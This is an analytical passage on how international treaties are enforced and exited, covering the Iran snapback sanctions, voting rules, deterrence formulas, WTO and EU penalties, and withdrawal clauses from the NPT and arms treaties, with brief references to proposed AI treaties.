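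Britain, France and Germany were still participants when they sent their own notification on 28 August 2025, less than two months before Resolution 2231 was due to expire. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. A proposal to extend the deal failed by the same count a week later. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) describes that proposal as a six-month postponement. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

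China, Iran and Russia called the notification "null and void". According to Security Council Report, they argued that the Europeans had sided with the United States after it left the deal, had kept some national sanctions on Iran, and had not exhausted the deal's dispute procedure. The first two objections resemble the point in the Danube judgment that a state's own earlier violation can undermine its right to end a treaty. The Europeans had started the dispute procedure in January 2020, and Sievers and Daws report that the participants then extended its time limit indefinitely. Britain replied that the resolution requires only a notification from a participant that believes there has been significant non-performance. The wording favours Britain, but no court had the authority to settle the matter for everyone, and each government has acted on its own reading.

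Russia and China hold that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that all the UN sanctions on Iran it had suspended ended with it. *Snapback*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, predicted that their refusal to recognise the sanctions would give other states an excuse to ignore them too. Russia and China have also obstructed the UN bodies that would monitor compliance. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the sanctions committee cannot work because it has no chair, and that the two countries rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which eleven members supported. In March the Council had voted by the same margin, 11 to 2 with two abstentions, to hold a debate on Iran, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme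 amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Russia and China could not veto the debate because the vote was procedural.

Western governments may now monitor the sanctions on Iran themselves. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) mentions a possible team outside the Security Council, like the one formed after UN monitoring of the North Korea sanctions ended in 2024. Such a team can publish evidence of violations, but Russia and China are unlikely to accept its authority.

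The snapback has not restored inspections either. Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 the IAEA still could not verify Iran's 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The agency's board had reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* dates the board's finding of non-compliance to June 2025, whereas Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates it to June 2026. Both articles say Russia and China will probably prevent new UN penalties. When the board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it did not.

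The inspectors had already left in June 2025, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, so the snapback did not cause that loss of access. A later war makes the effect of the sanctions even harder to isolate. The automatic vote worked as its designers intended, but two permanent members could still weaken the result by refusing to carry out the sanctions.

### Choosing a voting rule

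Anyone designing an enforcement body, such as the Executive Council in a draft AI treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has to choose among rules like these.

| Rule | Who can stop a penalty | Speed | Likely abuse | Acceptability to great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any member, including the accused | Slow, often with no decision | Violators protect themselves and their friends | High |
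| Majority | A large enough group | Fast once a majority exists | A bloc punishes its rivals | Low for a power that expects to lose votes |
| Unanimity minus the accused | Any friend of the accused | Slow | Violators protect one another | Low for a power without reliable friends |
| Automatic trigger | Those who can win a vote to stop it | Set by a deadline | One state makes a false or self-serving accusation | High for those who hold the trigger, low for likely targets |

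Excluding an accused state from the vote makes a penalty possible, but one ally with a veto can still block it. Suppose five members each have a veto, and one of them is accused. If the accused can vote, the chance of a penalty is practically zero. If it cannot, and each of the other four has an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting, the chance rises to 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent. If one of the four is a dependable ally of the accused, the chance falls back to zero. The European Union has this problem because a finding that a member seriously and persistently violates the Union's values requires unanimity among the other governments. The Union began proceedings against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018. Hungary promised to block any such finding against Poland, and Poland could do the same for Hungary.

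A majority rule stops a loyal ally from blocking a decision against a state in breach, but it can leave a great power permanently outvoted, as the Soviet Union feared in 1946. A higher threshold, such as the two-thirds majority that the chemical weapons conference needs, gives some protection against a hostile bloc. Great powers have accepted such a threshold where the penalty is limited, but they have kept their veto over sanctions and war.

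Automatic triggers suit a short breakout time because enforcement goes ahead even if states delay a decision. To reduce false accusations, drafters could require an independent technical body to confirm the facts before the countdown to enforcement begins, though governments would then fight over who sits on that body. Drafters could also let a large majority stop the process. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a short-notice inspection requested by one party against another goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within twelve hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

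A state can still stop an automatic rule from working by keeping posts empty. Since 1995, members of the World Trade Organization have had to accept rulings in trade disputes unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The United States could not veto a ruling, but it blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and by December 2019 too few remained to hear a case. A losing state can now leave a ruling unresolved by appealing to a body that cannot hear the appeal. Russia and China used the same weakness when they left the Iran committee without a chair. A treaty could prevent this by keeping officials in place until their successors take over, or by naming substitutes in advance.

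All five permanent members voted for the snapback in 2015, but its target was Iran. The great powers also accepted near-automatic trade rulings against themselves, but the worst penalty was a loss of trade benefits. No great power has agreed in advance to let others impose severe sanctions on it, or attack it, without its further consent.

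## Penalties and when they are large enough

A council that reaches a decision in time can still choose a penalty too small to deter a violation. A government that weighs the consequences will keep a promise only if it expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. A few simple formulas based on this condition show what a penalty can achieve and how a state can get around it.

### The gain from cheating and the expected penalty

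Suppose Berin is deciding whether to exceed the missile cap in secret. Let *g* be what it would gain by cheating, *p* the chance that the others detect the violation, and *S* the harm that the penalty would do to Berin. If Berin keeps its gain even when the others catch it, cheating is worth *g* − *p* × *S* on average. Berin therefore does not cheat if

*g* < *p* × *S*.

Suppose Berin would gain *g* = 10 by cheating, the chance of detection is *p* = 0.5 and the penalty is *S* = 30, with the gain and penalty measured in whatever unit Berin's government uses to compare outcomes. The expected penalty is 15, so cheating would leave Berin 5 worse off on average. If the chance of detection drops to 0.2, the expected penalty is only 6, which is less than the gain from cheating. The other parties would then need a penalty above 50 to deter it.

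A veto weakens deterrence in the same way as poor inspections do. In the five-member council described earlier, the chance of a penalty is 66 per cent, so Berin's expected penalty falls from 15 to just under 10 and cheating becomes barely worthwhile.

*S* measures how much the penalty harms the violator, which may differ from how much the violation harms the victim. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that a penalty must hurt the violator at least as much as it could gain from the violation, and that fairness to the victim is a separate matter. If Berin gains 10 from a violation that harms Arda by 4, a penalty equal to that harm leaves Berin 6 ahead even when detection is certain.

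### Punishment by ending cooperation

Many treaties have no council, and the only penalty is that the other parties stop cooperating too. The usual model for this is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which according to Xinyuan Dai has largely shaped research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. Two states play a series of rounds, and in each round each of them either keeps its promise or cheats. The formula uses three payoffs:

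- *T*, the temptation, is what a state gets in a round when it cheats and the other keeps its promise.
- *R*, the reward, is what each gets when both keep their promises.
- *P*, the punishment, is what each gets when both cheat.

*T* is larger than *R*, which is larger than *P*. A state that keeps its promise while the other cheats gets less than *P*. In a single round, each state does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both end up with *P* although both would prefer *R*.

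Repetition helps because a state can respond to cheating in later rounds. Under the harshest response, which game theorists call the grim strategy, a single violation ends cooperation for ever. Whether this deters a government depends on its discount factor, δ, which is the value it places today on one unit of benefit in the next round. A government that keeps its promise in every round gets *R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − δ). One that cheats gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, or *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ). The first amount is at least as large as the second if

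δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, a government complies only if its discount factor is at least 0.5. A government that values next year's benefits at 95 per cent of this year's has a discount factor of 0.95, well above that threshold. If the temptation *T* rises to 50, the threshold rises to 47/49, or about 0.96, and the same government cheats.

Slow detection has much the same effect as impatience. Suppose the temptation is 10, which puts the threshold at 7/9, or about 0.78. A government with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 keeps its promise if the other side would notice a violation within a year. If noticing takes five years, each round lasts five years, and the discount factor per round is 0.95^5, or about 0.77. That is below the threshold, so the government does better by cheating.

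The grim strategy also hurts the state that carries it out. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, notes that after a violation both states would do better by agreeing to start again, so neither should believe a threat to stop cooperating forever. A milder strategy called Getting-Even avoids this problem. The violator has to keep its promise while the other side breaks its own, for as many rounds as the violator cheated. Because the punisher benefits during those rounds, it has no reason to let the violator off. This strategy can sustain full cooperation between two states, but it often fails with more.

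### When the violator escapes punishment

All of this assumes that the others can still punish the violator afterwards. If Berin's secret missiles allow it to destroy the forces of Arda and Corva, it may collect *T* in every later round as well. It would then lose nothing in later rounds by violating the agreement, so no discount factor would be high enough to deter it.

Cheating can be worthwhile for Berin even if it might be punished. Let *w* be the chance that cheating puts Berin beyond punishment and earns it 5 in every later round. Otherwise it gets 1 per round, as before. Its average payoff after cheating is then 1 + 4*w*, and the threshold becomes 2/(4 − 4*w*). The threshold is 0.5 with no chance of escape, about 0.67 with a one-in-four chance, and 1 with an even chance. At a threshold of 1, any government that discounts the future at all will cheat.

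Baruch was thinking of a prize of this kind when he worried that a country might seize an atomic plant. Supporters of the strictest AI treaties worry that a government might think it could control a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else. A government that expected to lose control of it would see no prize, so the danger depends partly on what leaders believe. Other states would have to act within the breakout time in either case.

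### Leaving to avoid the penalty

If the missile treaty has a withdrawal clause, Berin has another option. It can leave and build its missiles openly. Many penalties fall only on members, since a treaty body cannot suspend the vote or cut off the technical help of a state that has already gone. Let *L* be everything Berin would lose by leaving, such as trade benefits, inspections of its rivals and its good name. Berin stays and complies only if

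*g* < *p* × *S* and *g* < *L*.

With the earlier numbers (*g* = 10, *p* = 0.5 and *S* = 30) and a loss from leaving of *L* = 6, cheating is worth 10 − 15 = −5 to Berin, but leaving is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so Berin leaves. The other parties could raise the penalty for cheating to 300 and Berin would still leave, because it would never face that penalty. The loss from leaving therefore limits what penalties for members can achieve. To keep Berin in, the others must raise *L* above 10 or make the missiles less useful to it. A notice period, for instance, delays the gain and gives them time to respond.

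Berin might also cheat in secret and leave only if the others catch it. The Vienna Convention's rules imply that withdrawal would not cancel a penalty Berin already owed, but the others might be unable to collect it. If leaving does let Berin avoid the penalty in practice, it has a 0.5 probability of losing 6, so the plan is worth 10 − 3 = 7, which is more than it would get by leaving openly. To deter this plan, the others would have to raise the loss from leaving above 20 or make sure they could still collect the penalty after Berin left.

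Barrett argues that the most damage a member can do by breaking an agreement is to behave as it would if it had withdrawn, so a treaty that can credibly deter withdrawal needs nothing more to deter cheating. But his model assumes that every state can see what the others do. When a state can hide a violation, a penalty for leaving that is large enough to deter open withdrawal may not deter cheating.

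### Whether states comply without penalties

These calculations would matter less if, as Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance*, states usually keep their treaties for other reasons. In their view, governments save time by following established rules instead of recalculating their interests every week. Governments also negotiate treaties to suit those interests in the first place, and their officials feel obliged to obey the law. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can prove this with statistics, because it is unclear how to weigh, for example, Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

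"On Compliance" traces most apparent treaty breaches to unclear wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large social and economic changes take. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their yearly consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, which the treaty restricts. Most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. Penalties work by changing what a government chooses to do, so they would have been useless here, where governments had little choice. The parties set up a group of experts to deal with the problem, and the protocol became the first treaty under which members promised significant money to help poorer countries comply.

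Chayes and Chayes also think that a treaty can survive some deliberate violations. They compare treaties to speed limits, which police in the United States seldom enforce against drivers going a few miles an hour over. Their most serious example is a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The 1972 treaty on missile defences required early-warning radars to stand along the border and face outward, but this one stood 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed across Siberia. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar, and the treaty remained in force throughout.

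But the United States had made a solution a condition for progress on further arms control, which was a kind of penalty. In the 1970s, it had also used pressure to end South Korean and Taiwanese projects to build plants that could have extracted plutonium. Chayes and Chayes report both cases themselves. The evidence shows that formal sanctions are rare, but states had other ways to penalize a violation.

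Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally high but dispute the reason, since governments can choose treaties that they will find easy to keep. They illustrate this with a story about a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. After her district cuts rehearsals by 75 per cent, its orchestra still makes few mistakes, and she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestra switched to easier music.

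A treaty is *deep* if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Deeper treaties need stronger penalties because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. One model illustrates this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. If one country breaks a tariff treaty, the other suspends it for a number of periods. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a suspension of two periods to hold, but even the threat of permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, including a discount factor of 0.95, but the pattern follows from the growing temptation to cheat.

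States could comply with some arms control agreements without changing many of their plans. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number. The next agreement, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

Their clearest case of deliberate cheating is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships. Two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced. Neither unclear wording nor a lack of capacity explains these differences well. The list also includes the giant battleship *Yamato*, but Japan began building it in 1937, after lawfully leaving the treaty, so it is better evidence that a state can escape a treaty's limits by withdrawing.

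Oil pollution from tankers allows a more direct comparison. From 1954 to 1978, an international limit on how much oil ships could discharge had little success, and ships discharged many times the legal amount. States then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could easily check for the tanks, and port authorities could detain a ship without them, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Supporters of Chayes and Chayes credit the easier inspections, while Downs and colleagues stress the threat of detention. The change raised both *p* and *S* in the formula, so the case cannot show which mattered more.

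The strongest evidence against Downs and colleagues comes from the treaties at the end of the Cold War that eliminated medium-range missiles and cut strategic warheads by 40 per cent. These treaties were deep but had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so some of the cuts might have happened anyway. They may be right, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaties, and one could make the same reply about almost any deep treaty that states kept. They also concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than all enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

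Each side explains a different kind of treaty well. Help with reporting makes sense when a government wants to comply but cannot. An agreement that requires a great power to give up a decisive weapon demands a large change in its behavior, and states' compliance with easier treaties is weak evidence of whether they would keep it.

### Why large agreements can fail even when states keep their word

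Barrett objects that Chayes and Chayes consider whether members comply with treaties but not whether states join them, and that Downs and colleagues treat cheating and staying out as the same problem. He therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that every state keeps every treaty it joins, and asks how many would join.

He looks for a self-enforcing agreement, meaning one that each party prefers to keep, given how the others would respond, even with no authority above them. In the simplest version of his model, each country that cooperates bears a cost *c* and gives a benefit *d* to every country, including itself. Because *d* is smaller than *c*, no country cooperates alone. Non-members also receive the benefits, as they do when others cut greenhouse gases.

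If all *N* countries are members and one leaves, the others can punish it only by giving up their own efforts. Continuing without it earns each of them *d*(*N* − 1) − *c*, and giving up earns them nothing. They will carry out the threat only if continuing is no better than giving up, which means

*N* ≤ 1 + *c*/*d*.

With *c* = 4 and *d* = 3, the limit is two countries. If there were five and all cooperated, each would gain 11. But if one left, the other four would still gain 8 each by continuing, so the country that left would know they would not stop. The agreement unravels until only two members remain. They gain 2 each, and the three outsiders gain 6 each without doing anything.

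With *c* = 149 and *d* = 1, the limit rises to 150 countries. Each then gives up 149 to receive 150, a net gain of only 1. Barrett concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can include nearly every country only when cooperation brings little gain. Barrett (1994) had already found that environmental agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

He assumes that countries are identical and asks only whether *full* cooperation can last. Later models in which countries have different costs and benefits sometimes produce large agreements with large gains. In the basic model of this literature, a stable agreement has at most three members, according to *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*. Adding trade between the countries can make the group significantly larger, but this helps only if the extra members also bring larger cuts in emissions. The weakness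 of all these agreements is that members cannot punish a state for leaving without harming themselves.

### Tariffs and trade bans against outsiders

A penalty from outside the agreement can solve that problem. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposes that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that do not take part. A modest tariff can benefit the countries that impose it by shifting the terms of trade in their favour, so they would have a selfish reason to carry out the threat.

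Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of fifteen regions, with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. With no tariff, no region joined at any price. For a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of 3 per cent was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation, and for a price of $50, a tariff of 5 per cent achieved nearly all of them. At $100 a ton, cutting emissions cost so much that most regions preferred to pay the tariff, and even a tariff of 10 per cent did not get every region to join.

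In one of his examples, the carbon price is $25 and all the other rich countries have joined the club. Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion a year in trade by staying out, while joining would earn it $36.7 billion from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders. In the terms used above, *g* is 8.2 and *L* is 52.3, so the United States gains $44.1 billion a year by joining. Much of this advantage would disappear as more countries joined, because there would be fewer outsiders to tax.

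The results depend on the assumption that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus wanted governments to change trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but a large economy might retaliate anyway. The model also covers only one period, as early work on climate clubs generally did (Nordhaus 2021, *Dynamic climate clubs*), so it cannot show how a club would hold together as governments change.

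The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions against countries that did not join. Its Article 4 required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Bans on exports to non-members and on imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, came later. A non-member could avoid the bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits. The rules made it costly to stay out and discouraged companies from moving production to non-members. Proposed AI treaties would deny advanced chips to non-members for similar reasons.

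Every UN member state has since joined the protocol, but the trade ban may be only part of the reason. Barrett argues that protecting the ozone layer was so valuable and so cheap that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did. It was harder to persuade poorer countries to join, which was done partly with money, and to stop production from moving. Downs and colleagues add that most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. A similar trade ban might not be strong enough to hold together a more expensive agreement. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which required costlier cuts, had no comparable penalty for staying out.

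### Trade retaliation and European fines

The World Trade Organization (WTO) and the European Union have both written penalties for members into their rules. Downs and colleagues report that under the WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a losing state could block a ruling, and members used authorized sanctions only once. When governments agreed on deeper trade rules in the 1990s, they also made retaliation almost automatic. Downs and colleagues see this as support for their view that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement.

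A state that loses a WTO case first gets a reasonable period to change its policy. If it does not change the policy in time, it can offer compensation, usually better access to its market for other goods. If the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, for example by raising tariffs on the loser's exports. The request, like a ruling, can be blocked only if all members oppose it. The loser can ask arbitrators to check the amount of retaliation, which in most cases must equal the harm to the winner.

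This penalty is often too small to meet the test of *g* < *p* × *S*. It matches the victim's loss instead of the violator's gain, and it generally covers only the time after the deadline for compliance, so a state can profit from a violation for years while the case proceeds. Downs and colleagues suspect that political leaders want it this way because they know they will sometimes need to protect an industry for domestic reasons. On this view, leaders agree on penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to be worth accepting now and then.

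The size of the winning country's market matters too. In a dispute over cotton subsidies, Brazil won the right to retaliate against the United States on a large scale. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers while keeping the subsidies for the time being. Antigua won a case against the United States over online gambling and was allowed to suspend $21 million a year of its obligations to protect American intellectual property. That sum was trivial for the United States, and Antigua has not used the permission.

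As of 2026, states still have the right to retaliate, but only after a final ruling. A losing state can often prevent one by appealing to the WTO's appeal body, because that body has no members to hear the case. The European Union, China and other WTO members have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them. The EU also changed its law in 2021 so that it can retaliate when an opponent blocks a case this way. When the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners in 2025, China responded with its own tariffs without waiting for a WTO ruling.

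The European Union fines its members under Article 260 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The European Commission, the Union's executive, normally has to win two cases. In the first, the Court of Justice finds that a state has broken EU law. If the state does not comply with the judgment, the Commission can sue again and propose a fine based on how serious the breach is, how long it has lasted and how large a fine is needed to deter another. The Court can order a lump sum, a payment for each further day or month of delay, or both. The Court can impose a fine in the first case if a government has failed to report how it has put an EU directive into national law.

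The first such fine, in 2000, cost Greece 20,000 euros a day over a waste dump in Crete. In June 2024 the Court ordered Hungary to pay 200 million euros, plus a million for every day it continued to ignore an earlier judgment on the treatment of asylum seekers. At that rate, two years of refusal would bring the total to about 930 million euros. Hungary did not pay, and the Commission began deducting the money from EU funds due to Hungary.

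This system remains in use in 2026 and is harder to obstruct than the WTO's. An EU judge stays in office until a successor takes over, so a government cannot empty the court by blocking appointments. The Commission can also collect fines from any member that receives EU money. A country could avoid future fines by leaving the EU, as Britain did in 2020 for other reasons, but it would lose its EU funds and its place in the single market. For most members, that would cost far more than any fine the Court has imposed.

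## Withdrawal clauses and how states have used them

Britain could leave the European Union because the Union's treaty has a withdrawal clause. Most large treaties have one, usually near the end, among the articles on signature and ratification. Lawyers mostly treated these clauses as boilerplate until *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) compared them and counted how often states had used them. Their wording varies a good deal, and it determines how long a state must wait before its obligations end and whether it must give reasons for leaving.

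### The main kinds of clause

| Kind of clause | Example | Notice period | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit at any time | International Monetary Fund | None | Written notice |
| Free exit after notice | World Trade Organization | 6 months | None |
| Minimum period of membership | Paris Agreement on climate change | 12 months | No notice during a party's first three years |
| Exit at fixed intervals | Conventions of the International Labour Organization | 12 months | Usually open for one year in every ten |
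| Supreme-interests clause | NPT | 3 months | A statement of the reasons to the other parties and the Security Council |
| Fixed term with renewal | New START, on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | None when the term ends | Ten years, with one extension of up to five |
| No exit during armed conflict | Mine Ban Convention | 6 months | A state at war when the notice runs out stays bound until the war ends |

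Most withdrawal clauses do not require a state to give a reason. Helfer describes the usual notice as a letter of two or three paragraphs that gives the date of departure. But under the supreme-interests clauses in arms control treaties, a state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests, and it must name those events. The leaving state alone decides whether the events qualify. Other governments can dispute its reasons but cannot block its withdrawal.

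Drafters often combine these provisions. New START had a fixed term and a supreme-interests clause with three months' notice. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a supreme-interests clause with twelve months' notice, and it keeps a state that is at war bound until the fighting ends. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect prisoners and the wounded, postpone a warring state's exit until peace is made and the people they protect have gone home. Without such a rule, a government could drop its duties to prisoners just as it began to capture them.

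*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined a random sample of 142 treaties from the United Nations' published collection and found exit clauses in about 60 per cent of them. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The usual notice period was twelve or six months, and by Finke's reading of their data, a four-month period would fall at the 28th percentile. Helfer cautions in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that most of the sampled treaties were bilateral, and he suspects that exit clauses are more common in treaties with many members.

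Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods for withdrawal where states face something like the prisoner's dilemma. Treaties more often require a minimum period of membership before a state can give notice when the worry is that a government will later regret a promise it now wants to make. This suggests that negotiators choose the terms of exit with some care.

### What an exit right gains and costs

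A right to leave a treaty protects a state against surprises. Suppose Arda is deciding whether to sign the missile treaty, which Dalen has not joined. If Dalen stays weak, the treaty is worth 10 to Arda. If Dalen starts to arm, which Arda thinks has a 30 per cent chance of happening, Arda loses 2.5 for each month the treaty still binds it. With a notice period of twelve months, signing is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so Arda doesn't sign. Shortening the notice period to six months raises the value of signing to 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5, so Arda signs.

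A stricter missile cap would make each month of waiting more dangerous. If it doubled the monthly harm to 5 without raising the benefit, Arda would refuse even six months' notice but would accept four. Helfer argues more generally that an easy exit lets governments agree to deeper commitments than they would otherwise risk and leads more governments to join.

Corva has a different worry. It would have to spend 6 on scrapping missiles, and it would gain 10 only if Berin stayed in the treaty. If *q* is the chance that Berin leaves early, Corva signs only if

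10 × (1 − *q*) > 6,

so it stays out once it puts that chance above 40 per cent. The short notice period that brings Arda in may therefore keep Corva out. If Corva signs anyway, it may put off scrapping its missiles until it trusts Berin to stay.

A strict withdrawal clause can put governments off signing or push them into violations, but Helfer sees one advantage in negotiations, where it discourages governments that never seriously meant to comply. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) describes a common compromise, allowing withdrawal but requiring long notice. States keep the insurance of being able to leave, but no member can leave suddenly to exploit the others. Arda calculates, however, that each added month of notice makes this insurance worth less.

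Notice also helps the states that remain. They do not have to detect a violation or agree that one has occurred, because the leaving state has announced its plans. If it keeps complying until the notice runs out, the others can stop it in time as long as

time to choose a response + time to carry it out < notice period + breakout time.

A state can shorten its breakout time considerably by preparing during the notice period, and a treaty that bans only the finished weapon will not prevent this.

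A state with the right to leave a treaty can also use the threat of leaving to win concessions, especially if the other members need it. In the 1960s the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, which capped what airlines owed injured passengers, and cancelled the notice once it had won higher limits. In the 1990s the United States and the European Communities actually left a trade agreement, the GATT, which had special provisions for developing countries. They joined the World Trade Organization, whose rules members had to accept as a package. Developing countries had to accept the package too or lose their treaty rights in the two largest markets.

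Before they sign a treaty, governments consider the leverage that a right to withdraw would give. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state which expects to grow stronger gives up more by agreeing to a treaty that is hard to leave, because it could otherwise bargain for better terms later. It will therefore ask for easier exit or a larger share of the benefits at the start.

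### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. From 1975 a state left some treaty about once every ten days, but withdrawals held steady or fell slightly relative to the growing number of ratifications. Only 191, or 3.5 per cent, of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had ever had a withdrawal, so withdrawals were concentrated in a few agreements. The share was higher among older treaties, at 14 per cent of those concluded between 1945 and 1949.

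These figures are a poor guide to how often a state abandons an agreement its rivals care about. They count every exit equally, although many were administrative. For example, a state that ratifies a revised labour convention may automatically leave the old one, and its commitments may even grow. The figures also leave out threats to withdraw and any notice that a government cancelled before it took effect.

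*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) gives a narrower count, based mainly on press reports, of exits from 534 formal organizations with a secretariat and regular meetings. It lists 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or between three and four a year, with no recent increase. About half of the states that left later returned to the same organization. The data don't cover arms treaties that have no secretariat.

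Some scholars see withdrawal mainly as a last attempt to force change. States leave more often when their preferences have drifted away from those of other members and when their power is declining. A declining state has reason to act while it still has leverage, whereas a rising one can wait. By some estimates, governments carry out only about one in ten threats to leave. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets what countries pay each other for delivering mail, but stayed after winning better rates. The same year President Trump threatened to leave NATO, and other members sped up their increases in defence spending. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 had already given them reason to spend more.

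They found that nationalist and populist governments are not consistently more likely to leave, and neither are members of organizations with tough enforcement. The second finding is encouraging for supporters of strong penalties, but states choose which organizations to join, and those that would have left over strict enforcement may never have joined. Downs and colleagues saw the same weakness in evidence from high compliance rates.

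*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) argues that a government joins an international organization partly to commit itself, so leaving should damage its reputation and its chances of future cooperation. This would add to *L*, the loss from leaving, even where a treaty imposes no penalty. That added loss may not be enough to stop a state that wants a decisive weapon from leaving, and the best evidence on this comes from individual cases.

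### North Korea leaves the NPT twice

In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected held evidence of undeclared plutonium. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, citing an American military exercise with South Korea and the agency's conduct as the extraordinary events behind its decision.

The clause's three-month notice period delayed North Korea's exit and gave other governments time to respond. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider, and the United States opened direct talks. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. In October 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. North Korea learned from this response that giving notice of withdrawal could win concessions.

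The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It argued that it had only suspended its 1993 notice, with one day left to run. The NPT has no provision for suspending a notice, and many governments thought North Korea had to give a new one. The dispute made little practical difference, because a new notice would have run out in April. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February, but the Council had taken no action by then.

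The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have never settled whether North Korea withdrew from it. At their 2003 meeting, the chair kept the country's nameplate so that they would not have to decide whether to display it.

The Security Council imposed sanctions over the nuclear programme only after North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006. Five days later it unanimously adopted Resolution 1718 under Chapter VII. The resolution demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal, restricted its trade in heavy weapons and in goods for its missile and nuclear programmes, and ordered it to give up its nuclear weapons. It also required North Korea to meet the obligations of NPT parties, whether or not it was still a party. This legally removed much of what North Korea had gained by leaving, but it came nearly four years after the exit, and North Korea carried out five more tests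 by 2017.

### Three arms treaties between Washington and Moscow

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences, had a supreme-interests clause that required six months' notice of withdrawal. President Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, arguing that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. The Soviet Union, the original partner, no longer existed. Russia called the decision a mistake but had no way to contest it. The day after the treaty ended, in June 2002, Russia declared itself free of START II, but this had little effect on the United States because that arms reduction treaty had never entered into force. Within days the United States began building interceptor silos in Alaska.

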